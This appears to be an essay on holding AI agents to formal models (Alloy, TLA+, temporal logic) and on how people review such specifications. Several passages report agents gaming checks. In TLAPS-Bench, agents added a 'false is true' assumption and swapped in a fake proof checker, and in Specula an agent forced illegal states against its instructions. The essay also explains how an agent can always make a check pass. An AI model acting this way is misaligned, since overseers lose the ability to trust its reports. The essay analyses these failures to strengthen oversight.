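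A browser is harder to model because the website determines what each action does. Buttons that look identical may save a draft on one site and publish it on another, and a site's owner can change what they do at any time. On a few chosen sites, developers can map the buttons or, better, use a programming interface with fixed calls, and the narrow approach then works about as well as it does for the calendar. On the open web, the gate can reliably control which sites the agent contacts and, if it tracks where data came from, which data the agent sends them, but it can't reliably predict what a site will do next.

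Following Omohundro's advice, designers can sometimes avoid having to recognise purchases on every website. They can keep the user's card number away from the agent and have the gate release it only after a confirmation. But this assumes that a purchase requires a card number. If the user is logged in to a shop that has stored the card, the agent can buy something with one click, so the designers also have to keep the agent out of such accounts.

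## When the agent writes the model itself

People can take days to decide what could go wrong, write the rules and map the tools to them, while a language model can draft a specification in minutes. The calendar agent could therefore write its own. It would read the tools' documentation, propose a domain model and some properties, run the Alloy Analyzer until every check passed, and give its developers the result. The gate would then restrain the agent with rules the agent had chosen.

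Language models make mistakes when they write formal models, although newer language models make fewer. Better modelling skills don't solve another problem, which is that an agent benefits when a check passes and can often get a pass without making anything safer.

### Properties that cannot fail

*LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (Wayne, 2026) examines a project in which a language model wrote the specifications. The Alloy file describes when one computer may import a snapshot of data from another. It doesn't compile, because it uses the values True and False without loading the library that defines them, so evidently nobody had run it. Running it would have helped little, because both its properties are tautologies, which are true whatever the facts are.

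Write P for "the policy allows unsigned imports" and Q for "the snapshot is signed". The file permits an import when P ∨ Q is true. Its two properties require the software to refuse an unsigned snapshot under a strict policy and allow it to accept a signed one:

- (¬P ∧ ¬Q) ⇒ ¬(P ∨ Q). Both sides of the arrow mean the same thing, so the property has the form A ⇒ A.
- Q ⇒ (P ∨ Q). If Q is true, then "P or Q" is true.

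The checks would therefore pass at any bound, although the file has a gap. Each snapshot has a set of signatures and a yes-or-no field for whether it is signed, but nothing connects the two. If a property required every snapshot imported under a strict policy to have at least one signature, the Analyzer would immediately find a snapshot that is marked as signed but has no signatures.

The deletion test would be misleading here. The property about signed snapshots only compares the definition of a permitted import with a copy of that definition, so it fails when Q is deleted from the definition. That failure would wrongly suggest that the property is a useful check.

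The project's TLA+ file has the same weakness. One action records a detected attack and sets the decision to "block" in the same step. The invariant requires the decision to be "block" whenever an attack has been detected. Wayne calls such properties "obvious" because they fail only if the author forgot a condition or an update. He argues that the value of formal methods lies in "subtle" properties, which can fail because of concurrency or steps that are far apart. The calendar's outdated confirmation is a subtle fault because the harmful email comes two steps after the user's approval.

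Wayne gives one counterexample to his own complaint. The engineer Cheng Huang had a language model write a specification with the demanding property that no read may return an older version of the data than an earlier write had committed. But Huang is an expert, and his system already had a complete specification in P. Wayne and a client could not get Claude to write a good liveness or step property even with explicit instructions. Wayne wrote the article in March 2026 and warned that it might be obsolete by June.

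### Valid syntax and faithful models

Language models could already write short formulas before then. *On the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Writing Alloy Formulas* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) asked o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 to formalise each of 11 textbook properties, such as "no element is related to itself", in 20 different ways. Both models generally did well. The Alloy Analyzer could check their answers by looking for differences from a reference formula, but this required a person to write a correct formula first.

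Complete specifications were much harder to write. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 language models. At best, 26.6 per cent of outputs had valid syntax and 8.6 per cent passed TLC. In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 English descriptions of 100 specifications and ran TLC on the 300 results. Thirty passed (10.0 per cent), but nine of those never left their initial state, and another nine checked only that each variable held the right type of value. That left 12 meaningful passes, or 4.0 per cent of the total.

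These figures understate what language models can do now. All three models date from 2025, and 64 per cent of the failures were well-formed specifications whose names didn't match the benchmark's configuration file. When the prompt supplied the names, the pass rate rose to 18.7 per cent. More importantly, 18 of the 30 passes tested almost nothing, since the configuration file only named the properties to check and left the language model to define them.

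Bisharat and colleagues also report a stricter figure of 1.7 per cent, which is harder to interpret. They replaced each checked invariant with TRUE and counted a pass only if TLC then failed. If an invariant already holds, replacing it with TRUE cannot by itself produce a violation. The test probably picks out invariants that the specification also uses elsewhere, for example to define its initial state. Introducing errors into the model while leaving the property unchanged would better test whether the property can catch errors.

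### SysMoBench: eleven real systems

SysMoBench, a benchmark that Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SysMoBench*, takes the choice of properties away from the language model. The task is to write a TLA+ model of an existing program from its source code. The eleven programs range from small locks in an operating system to the leader election in ZooKeeper, which has 5,360 lines. Each answer goes through four phases:

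1. A parser checks the syntax.
2. TLC runs the model and looks for errors in execution.
3. Trace validation compares the model with recorded behaviour of the real program.
4. TLC checks the model against safety and liveness properties that people wrote as templates. A language model fills in the names that the answer uses.

The team reran the benchmark in 2026 with newer language models and described the results in an article for SIGOPS, a society of operating-systems researchers. Scores for syntax were nearly perfect, but the averages were about 46 per cent for conformance and 41 per cent for invariants. Invariant scores ranged from 16 per cent for the weakest language model to 81 per cent for Gemini 3.1. Nearly all the language models did well on the small locks, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 25 per cent overall on two of the larger systems.

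Many failures occurred because the language model reproduced a textbook design instead of reading the code. When the team asked Claude to model etcd's version of Raft, it produced something close to the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper. Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper contained two such errors.

The first concerns how a server stores votes. In the code, a new vote from a server replaces its old one. Sonnet's model added each new vote to a set:

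recvVotes′ = recvVotes ∪ {newVote}

If a server votes for one candidate and then switches to another, the model keeps both votes. Any later step that counts votes can then reach a state that the real program never enters.

The other error concerns election rounds. When a ZooKeeper server in round 1 receives a message from round 2, it first moves to round 2 and then processes the message. Sonnet's model combined these steps into one action that can run only if the message's round is no later than the server's. The modelled server therefore never accepts a message from a later round, although real servers accept such messages in every election.

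Fusing the steps is the more dangerous error for an overseer because it removes real behaviour from the model. A check can then pass because the model leaves out the runs where something goes wrong. Keeping old votes adds behaviour, which may cause a false alarm.

The same asymmetry affects the invariant scores. In the original 2025 tests, the models violated 8.3 per cent of the safety properties but 41.9 per cent of the liveness properties. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to weak reasoning about time. Another likely reason is that a model that does very little automatically satisfies most safety properties, but a liveness property such as "every thread eventually releases its lock" requires something to happen.

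### Who interprets the traces

The conformance score also relies on a language model, which matches the names in each answer to those in the recorded traces. In his blog post *SysMoBench* (2026), the TLA+ specialist Murat Demirbas calls this metric contentious, partly because the formal model and the code may divide the same work into steps of different sizes. Cheng and colleagues had tested the matching by renaming and adjusting two models known to be correct. All ten variants received perfect scores, but the matching could still score incorrect models too highly.

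*Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (Dubray, 2026) gives an example of such generosity. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a TLA+ model of a lock in which "acquire" meant asking for the lock, not getting it. The coding agent grading the model noticed this, selected the matching events from the trace, and gave it 19 out of 19. With that meaning of "acquire", the model was consistent with the traces. A gate that assumed the usual meaning would have misinterpreted the model.

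Dubray also had four Claude models describe the same lock in JavaScript, this time with fixed meanings for the variables. All four descriptions passed the syntax, execution and invariant tests. Their differences showed only when he compared them with 28 recorded steps of the real lock. Opus 4.8 reproduced 25, Fable 5 and Sonnet 4.6 reproduced 14 each, and Haiku reproduced six. Haiku's lock could never leave its initial state. It satisfied mutual exclusion because no thread ever held the lock, and the six steps it reproduced were ones in which the real lock didn't change either.

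Fable's rule for releasing the lock depended on an extra bookkeeping variable that the comparison didn't set, so all 11 releases failed. When Dubray showed each language model its failed cases, Opus and Fable corrected everything in one round. Haiku had made no progress after three rounds.

Feedback was less effective on a larger system. For etcd's Raft, none of the 20 first attempts passed every phase, and one round of repair improved some language models' answers but made another's worse.

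### Specula: pressure from both sides

The SysMoBench team has since built Specula, which guides a coding agent through a procedure for writing and repairing TLA+ models. The SIGOPS article reports that it achieves full marks for conformance and invariants on the benchmark's tasks. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes running the tool on 48 open-source systems, where it found 249 faults and reproduced them in the real code. Of these, 207 were new. The team had reported 89 to the developers, who had confirmed 68.

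Specula works in five stages:

1. The agent reads the code, documents, tests and past bug reports and proposes properties, citing evidence for each.
2. It writes a TLA+ model with the details those properties need, and smaller models of situations that look risky.
3. It adds logging to the real program and repairs the model until it permits the recorded traces.
4. TLC searches the model for violations of the properties.
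5. For each violation, the agent writes a test that tries to force the real program through the same events.

On five of the 48 systems, the team compared this procedure with an ordinary coding agent, Claude Code. They scored the models with SysMoBench's metrics, using invariants they wrote themselves.

| Setup | Conformance | Invariants | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 70% | 84% | 2 |
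| The same, with the official TLA+ tools | 75% | 82% | 3 |
| Specula with Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 62 |
| Specula with Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 90% | 10 |
| Specula with Haiku 4.5 | 51% | 17% | 0 |

The table helps explain the gap between Specula's full marks and the benchmark's averages of 46 and 41 per cent. Those averages cover many language models of varying strength, without Specula's procedure for testing and repairing a formal model. A strong coding agent does much better even without it, though on different systems. The official tools add little, because they can check that a formal model runs but not whether it matches the program. Specula's largest advantage comes from repeatedly comparing the formal model with the code and correcting it. This takes longer and costs more, with a median of 3.7 hours and $57 per system.

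An agent that has to make a trace pass can loosen the model so that it allows more behaviour, much as the ARC-AGI-3 agent could add a special case for an awkward observation. While modelling the Raft code in Kudu, a data storage system, Specula's agent had trouble reproducing how a server updates its log, so it made every incoming message overwrite the end of the log. The traces then passed, but an old message that arrived late could now erase committed entries in the model. TLC found the error because it violated a basic property of Raft, that servers never disagree about committed entries. The correct repair overwrites entries only where they conflict with the message.

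If L is the set of logged runs, M the runs the model allows and P the runs that satisfy the properties, Specula requires

L ⊆ M ⊆ P

The agent can't satisfy both L and P just by making the model looser or tighter, but many wrong models still satisfy both. A model may leave out real behaviour that no trace recorded, or allow behaviour that can't happen in the real system but that no property forbids.

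Dubray tested the left-hand side with a deliberately loose model of his lock, in which any thread might hold the lock after one acquired it. The model reproduced all 28 recorded changes when the test required only that the right result be possible, but 11 when the right result had to be the only possible one. The stricter test suits a simple lock, but it would wrongly reject a model of a system in which several outcomes are legitimate.

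### Properties taken from the code

Specula's agent also proposes P, the right-hand side of the squeeze. In Raft, a server normally treats an entry as committed only once a majority of servers have it in permanent storage. Specula's agent found that MongoDB can be set to accept an entry once a majority have it in memory, which is faster but less durable. The agent therefore replaced the usual property with a weaker one, that no server reports an entry as committed before having it in its own log.

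This was sensible, because the project's history showed that the developers had chosen the weaker guarantee. For an agent that describes its own work, the same method could make existing misbehaviour the standard. If the calendar agent has always told colleagues why a meeting moved, a property based on its records might permit those disclosures. Of the invariants Specula generated, 87 per cent cite the code or its comments as evidence, and only 20 per cent cite documentation or reference literature.

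The agent also revised its invariants for 36 of the 48 systems. In one case, it claimed that a network link's two gateways are never both on standby. TLC kept finding legitimate exceptions, such as when one gateway hands over to the other, and the agent needed four revisions to get the invariant right. Each revision was justified, but an agent that wanted to hide a fault could revise an invariant in the same way to allow the fault as an exception.

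Specula has some protection against its agent's mistakes because it looks for violations. If a bad model or property causes a false alarm, the agent will usually fail to reproduce the fault in the real program. There is no equivalent test when Specula finds no violations. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the invariants may not cover everything a system should do, so some bugs may go undetected. The 249 reproduced faults are therefore strong evidence that the violations Specula finds are real, but much weaker evidence that a system is safe when Specula finds none.

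Specula's agent succeeds when it finds a violation, whereas the calendar agent has an incentive to pass the check because it can then get on with its work.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose the calendar agent writes the four-action model from earlier, in which it may email an event's title to Bob once the user has confirmed it. TLC finds the four-step leak, in which the agent emails a private title on the strength of an outdated confirmation. The agent has to change something, and each of these changes makes the check pass:

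| Change | Can the real agent still leak the title? |
|---|---|
| Changing the title withdraws the confirmation. | No |
| The model treats every new title as harmless. | Yes |
| An email counts as a leak only if the user never confirmed any title. | Yes |
| The search stops after three steps. | Yes |

Only the change in the first row repairs the design. The others alter the model, the property or the bound, and any one of them is enough to make the check pass. An agent that controls all three can therefore always produce a specification that passes, whether or not the design is safe.

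How much a pass should reassure an overseer depends on how much more often safe designs pass than unsafe ones:

odds of safe after a pass = odds of safe before × Pr(pass if safe) / Pr(pass if unsafe)

An overseer might think the odds are 4 to 1 that a design is safe. If other people fixed the specification's properties and bound, perhaps 95 per cent of safe designs would pass the check and 10 per cent of unsafe ones. A pass would then raise the odds to 38 to 1, or about 97 per cent. If the agent may change anything until the check succeeds, perhaps every safe design would pass, along with 95 per cent of unsafe ones, and a pass would raise the odds only to 4.2 to 1, or 81 per cent. These figures are invented, but a pass will change the odds little whenever almost every design passes, safe or unsafe.

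An agent can get an unsafe design past the check without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose each draft of the model for an unsafe design has a 10 per cent chance of passing by accident, and the agent keeps writing independent drafts until one passes. The chance that it succeeds within 20 drafts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. The developers should therefore keep the failed drafts and record what changed between them. TraceFix's language model sometimes responded to a timeout by lowering the limit on queued messages, which is the kind of change such a record would show.

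Some attempts are plainly cheating. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TLAPS-Bench*, asked agents to write proofs about TLA+ specifications, which a separate program then checks. They caught three tricks in real runs:

- An agent added an assumption equivalent to "false is true". As with contradictory facts in Alloy, the theorem then became trivial to prove.
- An agent based its proof on a supporting statement whose own proof it had left out.
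- An agent replaced the proof checker with a short script that reported that all 214 parts of the proof had succeeded.

Specula had a similar problem with a weaker language model, Sonnet 4.6. In that test, 39 false alarms reached the stage where the agent has to reproduce the fault in the real program. In 33 cases, the agent tried, failed and correctly withdrew the claim. In the other six, it forced an illegal state into the running program to make the fault appear, although its instructions prohibited this. The team saw no such violation with Opus 4.8, which is encouraging, but a more capable agent might also cheat in ways the team wouldn't notice.

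### Keeping some files out of the agent's reach

A natural division of labour is for people to specify the properties and the agent to write the transitions, as in SysMoBench. Describing how tools behave is tedious work that language models now do fairly well, and recorded traces can expose many of their mistakes. Deciding what counts as harm requires knowing what people want, which may not be in the tools' code.

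In the calendar example, people have to specify both the property "nothing has leaked" and what counts as a leak. In the small model, *leaked* is a variable, and the rule for sending an email determines when it becomes true. If the agent writes that rule, it can leave *leaked* false forever without changing the property. The definition of a leak has to use things the gate records, such as the recipient, the attendees and the labels on the data that went into the email.

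The developers should also supply examples of what must remain possible, as the `useful` predicate did for moving a meeting and telling Bob. These examples would rule out a model like Haiku's lock, which never does anything. They can also set a minimum bound, and store all of this in files that the agent can read but not change.

Cheng and colleagues apply the same principle more strictly in TLAPS-Bench. People supply both the model and the properties, and the agent writes only the proof. It may add definitions and supporting statements, but not assumptions, constants or variables. The agent must prove every supporting statement, and the final check runs on a copy of the software that the agent has never touched. In Alloy, a similar policy would let the agent add a `check`, which can only reveal more problems, but not a `fact`, which can hide them.

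A proof also means that nobody has to choose a bound. Agents have used the system to prove properties of several database logging protocols that engineers had tested heavily with model checkers but never proved. On the benchmark itself, the best language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of 70 properties (44.3 per cent). A failed attempt uses computing time but can't make an unsafe formal model look safe, so trust in the agent matters much less. People must still check that the formal model describes the real tools.

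### A second system as the examiner

If people don't have time to write the properties or examples, a separate language model could write them from the English requirements. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, tried this with GPT-5 and Alloy. They asked GPT-5 for small situations that satisfied each of 43 requirements and others that broke it. A specification fails the test if it forbids a situation it should allow or allows one it should forbid.

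With three situations of each kind, 96 per cent were valid. Cunha and Macedo then ran the tests on thousands of incorrect specifications that students had written. The tests missed an average of 38 per cent of the wrong specifications for a requirement when they used one situation of each kind, and about 6 per cent when they used five of each. People can also read these situations more easily than a logical formula, since each describes a particular set of students, courses and grades.

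The 6 per cent figure is optimistic because it covers only the 35 requirements for which all ten of GPT-5's tests were valid, which excludes cases in which GPT-5 misunderstood the requirement. In the requirement "A professor cannot teach colleagues", for example, "colleagues" was intended to mean professors who teach a course together. In all three runs of the experiment, GPT-5 took it to mean all other professors, as many students had.

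Two language models can easily share such a misreading. If the calendar agent and the examiner both take "private" to mean "medical", the agent's specification will pass every test but still allow the agent to reveal an appointment with a divorce lawyer. Using language models from different companies may help, but not with an ambiguity that also misleads people. It is better to ask the user about any situation on which the two language models disagree, and about a few on which they agree.

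### When people write the model

In the strictest arrangement, people write the model and the agent never sees it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) used this arrangement to test how well agents plan. The researchers wrote each task in PDDL, the classical planning language, and had GPT-5 translate it into plain English for the agent. Software checked every action against the original PDDL. A translation error could cause the agent to fail, but it couldn't make the check less strict.

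The best setup solved 78 per cent of the solvable tasks when it submitted a complete plan. When agents acted one step at a time, no setup solved more than 40 per cent. One forbidden action ended the attempt, and agents often acted without looking at the current state first. They recognised an impossible task in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. The language models included the old Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so current agents would probably do better. Real agents could also receive an explanation after a forbidden action and try again.

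*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) seems to describe another system in which people write the whole model. An expert describes a domain in an ontology, a formal account of the things in it, what can happen to them and which rules apply. Agents then propose changes, and a central program accepts a change only if every invariant will still hold. Sterling proves that no accepted change can break an invariant, whatever the agents propose.

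But people write only the ontology. A language model derives the agents' roles, the invariants and the program's code from it. The proof explicitly doesn't cover invariants that fail to express the real policy. One of Sterling's examples concerns which drug tests an Arizona health programme will pay for. A patient who has gone more than 90 days without a positive result may have three detailed tests in 90 days, but a new positive result changes the limit to one every seven days. If the language model derived the limit of three and missed the change, the system would approve tests that the programme won't cover, and its log would record that every invariant held.

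Sterling suggests that the expert follow a patient through the whole process and ask, at each change, whether the invariants block everything the policy prohibits. The expert has to do this without relying on the language model's list, because a missing rule won't be on it.

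## Can people oversee an agent by reviewing its model?

Sterling's drug-testing system works only if an expert notices when the rules leave something out. Any system that holds an agent to a formal model needs the same kind of judgement, because software can check that the agent obeys the specification, but a person has to decide whether an agent that obeys it would behave acceptably.

Supporters of formal logic often assume that people can oversee an agent by reviewing its model. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, examined 25 papers claiming that temporal logic, a notation for rules about time, makes systems easier for people to interpret. None of the papers had tested the claim on people, so Siu and colleagues ran an experiment.

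### Judging every plan that a rule allows

The experiment used signal temporal logic (STL), in which G[0,30] p means that p holds at every step from 0 to 30, and F[0,30] p means that p holds at least once in that period. Participants saw a map of a capture-the-flag game and an STL specification that limited how the blue team could move. To win, blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Participants had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, at least one would lose, or no plan could meet the specification.

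A simple invented specification shows why this is hard:

F[0,30](at the flag) ∧ F[0,30](at home)

The rule allows the robot to walk to the flag, stay there and lose, even though it seems to tell the robot to fetch the flag and return. Because the robot starts at home, the "return" half of the rule is true before the robot moves. To notice this loophole, a reviewer has to look for a plan that no sensible player would choose.

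The 62 participants came from a university's volunteer pool and from formal-methods research groups. Each judged 30 specifications and earned extra money for correct answers. On average they got 13.6 right, or 45 per cent. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. An overseer with this habit would approve most of the specifications they should reject.

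Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants most familiar with the subject were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no detectable difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main difficulty.

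### Drawing the plans first

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people judge specifications better if they work through examples. The 55 participants judged each of ten specifications for a simpler game as "valid" or "invalid", so guessing would score 50 per cent. In the game, a robot had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming next to a red player. Before answering, two groups had to draw either three winning paths on the map to support "valid" or one losing path to support "invalid". For one of these groups, software rejected any path that broke the specification.

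| Group | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in score were not statistically significant, and familiarity with formal methods made no significant difference. These figures exclude eight people who gave up. By the usual standards, an experiment with about 15 people per group and scores this varied can reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more. Detecting a five-point improvement would take about 140 people per group. The results therefore show that one session of drawing doesn't turn novices into reliable reviewers, but they don't rule out a modest benefit.

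Without feedback, 34 per cent of the paths people drew broke the specification, so some people had misunderstood the rule they were judging. Even people who understood the rule could draw three permitted, winning paths and still miss a losing one. When a specification was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with paths that obeyed it. One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. A model checker likewise considers every choice, sensible or not.

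Both experiments may underestimate what a trained overseer could do, because most participants had just learned the notation and the game was new to them. Siu and colleagues cite earlier research on Z, another specification language, in which years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training. Students on a specification course correctly interpreted 89 per cent of Z's symbols, but only 63 per cent of its incomplete operations.

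People should also rarely do this task by hand, because once somebody has defined winning, a program can search for a losing plan. Overseers are needed for harms that nobody has defined. Hurley and colleagues argue that if people can't check a specification against a simple goal, they will do worse with a complicated one. This seems right if people have to imagine the bad run themselves, but it is less clear if software shows them the run, because a user may recognise an embarrassing email at once without having thought to forbid it.

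### The missing "always"

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied a more basic question, whether people understand what a formula means. The project began after a roboticist made a mistake while explaining linear temporal logic (LTL) in a talk, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. LTL resembles STL but describes the order of states, without numerical time limits. The team collected questions from one class of students, then put the most revealing ones to two later classes and to 29 researchers who had used LTL.

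| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a formula into English | 23% wrong | 15% wrong | 24% wrong |
| Translate English into a formula | 47% wrong | 28% wrong | 47% wrong |

Reading formulas is easier than writing them, which is encouraging if an agent writes them and a person only reviews them. But these were short formulas chosen because people had found them tricky. If a specification contained ten like them and errors were independent, a researcher with 85 per cent accuracy on each would have about a 20 per cent chance of reading them all correctly.

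The most common mistake in writing was to leave out "always". In LTL, a formula with no such word describes only the start of a run. For example, the calendar agent must lose the user's confirmation whenever it changes an event's title. In Electrum, which adds LTL to Alloy, a modeller might write

`retitle implies after not ok`

where `after` means "in the next state". This tests only the first step. No event exists at the start, so the first step can't change a title, and the property holds even in the faulty model that leaks. The correct version is

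`always (retitle implies after not ok)`

An overseer who mentally supplies the missing word will approve a property that tests nothing, much like the tautologies that language models sometimes write.

In LTL, "no email until the user confirms" also requires the user to confirm eventually, so a run in which the user refuses violates the property. About half of the 2021 students missed this requirement when translating formulas into English.

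Some misreadings have a cheap remedy. Electrum's word `after` confused students, and the researchers' data suggest that renaming it `next_state` helped.

### Five ways to show the same rule

An overseer doesn't have to start with the formula. The table shows the calendar's privacy rule in several forms.

| Form | What the overseer sees | What the overseer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | ∀ email s, ∀ event e used in s: recipient(s) ∈ attendees(e) | Work out everything the rule allows |
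| Paraphrase | Everyone who receives an email attends every event it draws on. | The same, and trust the translation |
| Example trace | The agent moves the meeting, then tells Bob the new time. | Imagine the traces that are missing |
| Counterexample | The agent tells Bob about an appointment he does not attend. | Find the cause and decide whether it matters |
| Answer to a question | "Can Bob learn an appointment's title?" "Yes, if the user confirms it." | Think of the right question |

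Rewriting a formula can make it easier to read. The seminar report by Chechik and colleagues describes an experiment by Shevrin and Maoz, who tested 181 people on 59 formulas built from "and", "or" and "not". Removing negations and reducing the number of operators were among the changes that helped most. A second experiment, with 57 people, strongly supported an algorithm that rewrites formulas automatically. Rewriting could also make the calendar's rule easier to read. "No email draws on an event that its recipient does not attend" means the same as the table's paraphrase but contains two negatives.

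When a language model paraphrases a formula in English, it may hide a mistake in the formula. If the formula lacks "always", the language model may add the word to the English because the author probably meant it. The overseer would then approve a correct English sentence while the gate or model checker used the faulty formula. Software can avoid this by building the English mechanically from the formula, though the sentences will be clumsier.

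Alloy usually explains a failure with a counterexample, but counterexamples don't always help. At the same seminar, Alcino Cunha described a large user study with Alloy4Fun, a website where students practise writing Alloy. The site draws a diagram of a counterexample when an answer is wrong, and some students had seemed to struggle with these diagrams. The study compared them with other kinds of hint. Showing students the exact location of the error was the only hint that improved their immediate performance, and no hint improved what they remembered later.

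In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) tried to make counterexamples clearer for engineers at Bosch, a maker of car parts. Their software names the components and requirements that conflict and highlights the relevant states and variables. Thirteen engineers who already knew formal methods looked at a model checker's raw output and then the explained version. Most found the explanation quicker and easier to understand. But the study had no control group, and the engineers' views may have improved partly because they saw the explained version second.

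Hurley and colleagues propose that software could select edge cases, traces that only just satisfy the specification. For the calendar, one such trace would have the agent read a title Bob isn't allowed to see, then immediately email him one he is allowed to see. This would direct attention to the traces people tend to overlook, but Hurley and colleagues have not tested it.

### OpenShell: asking what a change would allow

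Permissions are a promising place to let overseers ask questions, because they often need to judge a small change to a long policy. OpenShell is software from NVIDIA that runs agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and networks. A policy states which programs may contact which servers and what they may do there. When the policy blocks an agent, the agent can propose a change. NVIDIA says that the user has the final approval, but OpenShell's development notes describe a more selective procedure:

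1. The sandbox blocks a request, and the agent proposes a narrow change to the policy.
2. A program called the policy prover looks for risky permissions that the change would add.
3. If it finds none, OpenShell approves the change automatically. Otherwise the change waits for a person.
4. After approval, the sandbox loads the new policy and the agent tries again.

Suppose the policy lets the program `curl` read from GitHub, a site for sharing code, with the user's credentials. The agent proposes that `curl` should also be able to send PUT requests, which can replace a file. In its simplest form, the question for the prover is

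∃ x: new(x) ∧ ¬old(x)

or, in English, is there an action x that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't? Each action has a program, a server, a port, a type of request and other details. A solver looks for values that make the formula true, just as Alloy looks for a counterexample. Here it finds a PUT request from `curl` to GitHub. In an example from OpenShell's documentation, the reviewer sees this finding:

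`capability_expansion: PUT on api.github.com:443 via /usr/bin/curl`

The reviewer only has to decide whether the agent's task requires changing something on GitHub, and doesn't need to read the rest of the policy. If the formula has no solution, the new policy adds no action that the model can describe. In that case the solver has considered every possible action, which participants in the capture-the-flag experiments struggled to do.

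The prover reports four kinds of risk. Three involve programs gaining new ways to use the user's credentials, and the fourth involves access to internal addresses where cloud services may hand out credentials. Taken literally, this list does not cover permission to contact an ordinary website without credentials. An agent could upload private data to such a site, so the safety of automatic approval depends on how complete the list is.

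A series of small changes can also add up to something no reviewer would have approved at once. OpenShell's developers have explored a second query that addresses this:

∃ x: candidate(x) ∧ ¬maximum(x)

The query compares each proposed policy with a fixed maximum instead of with the current policy, so it finds any modelled permission beyond that maximum, however many changes the agent has already made. The development notes describe it as a research experiment, while NVIDIA's product page already lists checking permissions against operators' boundaries as a use of the prover. Someone still has to review the maximum, but only when it changes.

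Similar queries work for other reviews. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) describes a verifier for CEL, a language for writing policy rules. In one example, an agent rewrites a rule that allows ports 80 and 443 in production. If the agent leaves out a pair of brackets, the new rule may allow port 443 everywhere. The verifier can find a case that the old and new rules treat differently, so the reviewer doesn't have to spot the missing brackets.

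ClauZ3, an experimental tool, applies this kind of review to a whole task. The agent writes a program that will call its tools, and a prover establishes guarantees about the program, such as that it will email only Bob. The user approves the guarantees instead of reading the program. The guarantees cover every branch of the program, but the user must notice if an important one is missing. For example, a guarantee that the program will email only Bob doesn't limit what the email says.

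### Approving actions one by one

Many agents ask the user before a risky action. RefineAct's gate, for example, averaged about 1.6 questions per task. At that rate, a user who gave an agent 20 tasks a day would answer about 32 questions, nearly all about harmless actions.

Brenner Axiom's *NVIDIA OpenShell* quotes NVIDIA's security testers as saying that developers faced with many requests "simply approve potentially risky actions without reviewing them". The remark is second-hand and has no figures behind it, so it is weak evidence of how common or serious the problem is. It is plausible, though, because the capture-the-flag participants leaned towards approval even when they were paid for accuracy and considered only one decision at a time.

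Individual questions also tend to lack context. "Allow an email to Bob?" looks the same whether the title is harmless or the agent has changed it to something private since the user last agreed. A gate that tracks the model's state can include that context in the question, as in "The title has changed since you agreed to share it. May Bob see the new one?" The user benefits from the model without ever seeing it. The gate can also skip the question and allow the email when the user's earlier confirmation is still valid.

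A reviewer who approves policy changes has fewer questions to answer than one who approves each action, but a mistaken approval can do more damage. Once the reviewer has allowed PUT requests to GitHub, the agent can send a thousand of them. A sensible compromise is to let a policy cover actions that are easy to undo and have the reviewer approve the others individually.

### Plans and logs in ordinary language

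An overseer could instead read the agent's plan in plain language. "Move the meeting to three and let Bob know" is easy to understand, and a user might see immediately that three o'clock is a bad time. But the user can't tell from this sentence what the email will contain or what the agent will do if the calendar rejects the change. A plain-language plan is therefore a good way to check whether the agent has understood the request, but a poor way to check everything the plan permits.

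Logs record what the agent did, but they can be too long to read. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether organising the evidence helps a reviewer find decisions that the user should check. In one test, they changed five documented behaviours in a program without making its existing tests fail. For example, a program meant to accept only exact answers might accept similar ones. In another test, they used 100 real coding sessions and hid the user's later complaint from the reviewer.

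The reviewers were eight language models. In some runs they saw the original material, and in others they saw it grouped into linked behaviours, with each piece of evidence traceable to its source. Grouping raised the average score for identifying the decision in the real sessions from 0.42 to 0.47. Scores for locating the evidence for the changed behaviours improved more, with GPT-5.6 Sol's rising from 0.46 to 0.67. The models still missed much of what users later objected to, even though they don't get bored. The groupings also involved no formal model, so the experiment supports giving overseers structured evidence but doesn't show that Alloy or TLA+ would help.

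A log may also lack the information an overseer needs. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, point out that checking a rule against a log has three possible results: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or nobody can tell. If every relevant entry lacks a field that the rule needs, nobody can tell, however long the log is. For example, if the calendar's log records each recipient but not which events the email drew on, nobody can use it to check the privacy rule.

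A domain model is useful here even if the overseer never reads it, because its preconditions and properties list the variables the log must record. Nian and colleagues found that checking actions before they ran and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds.

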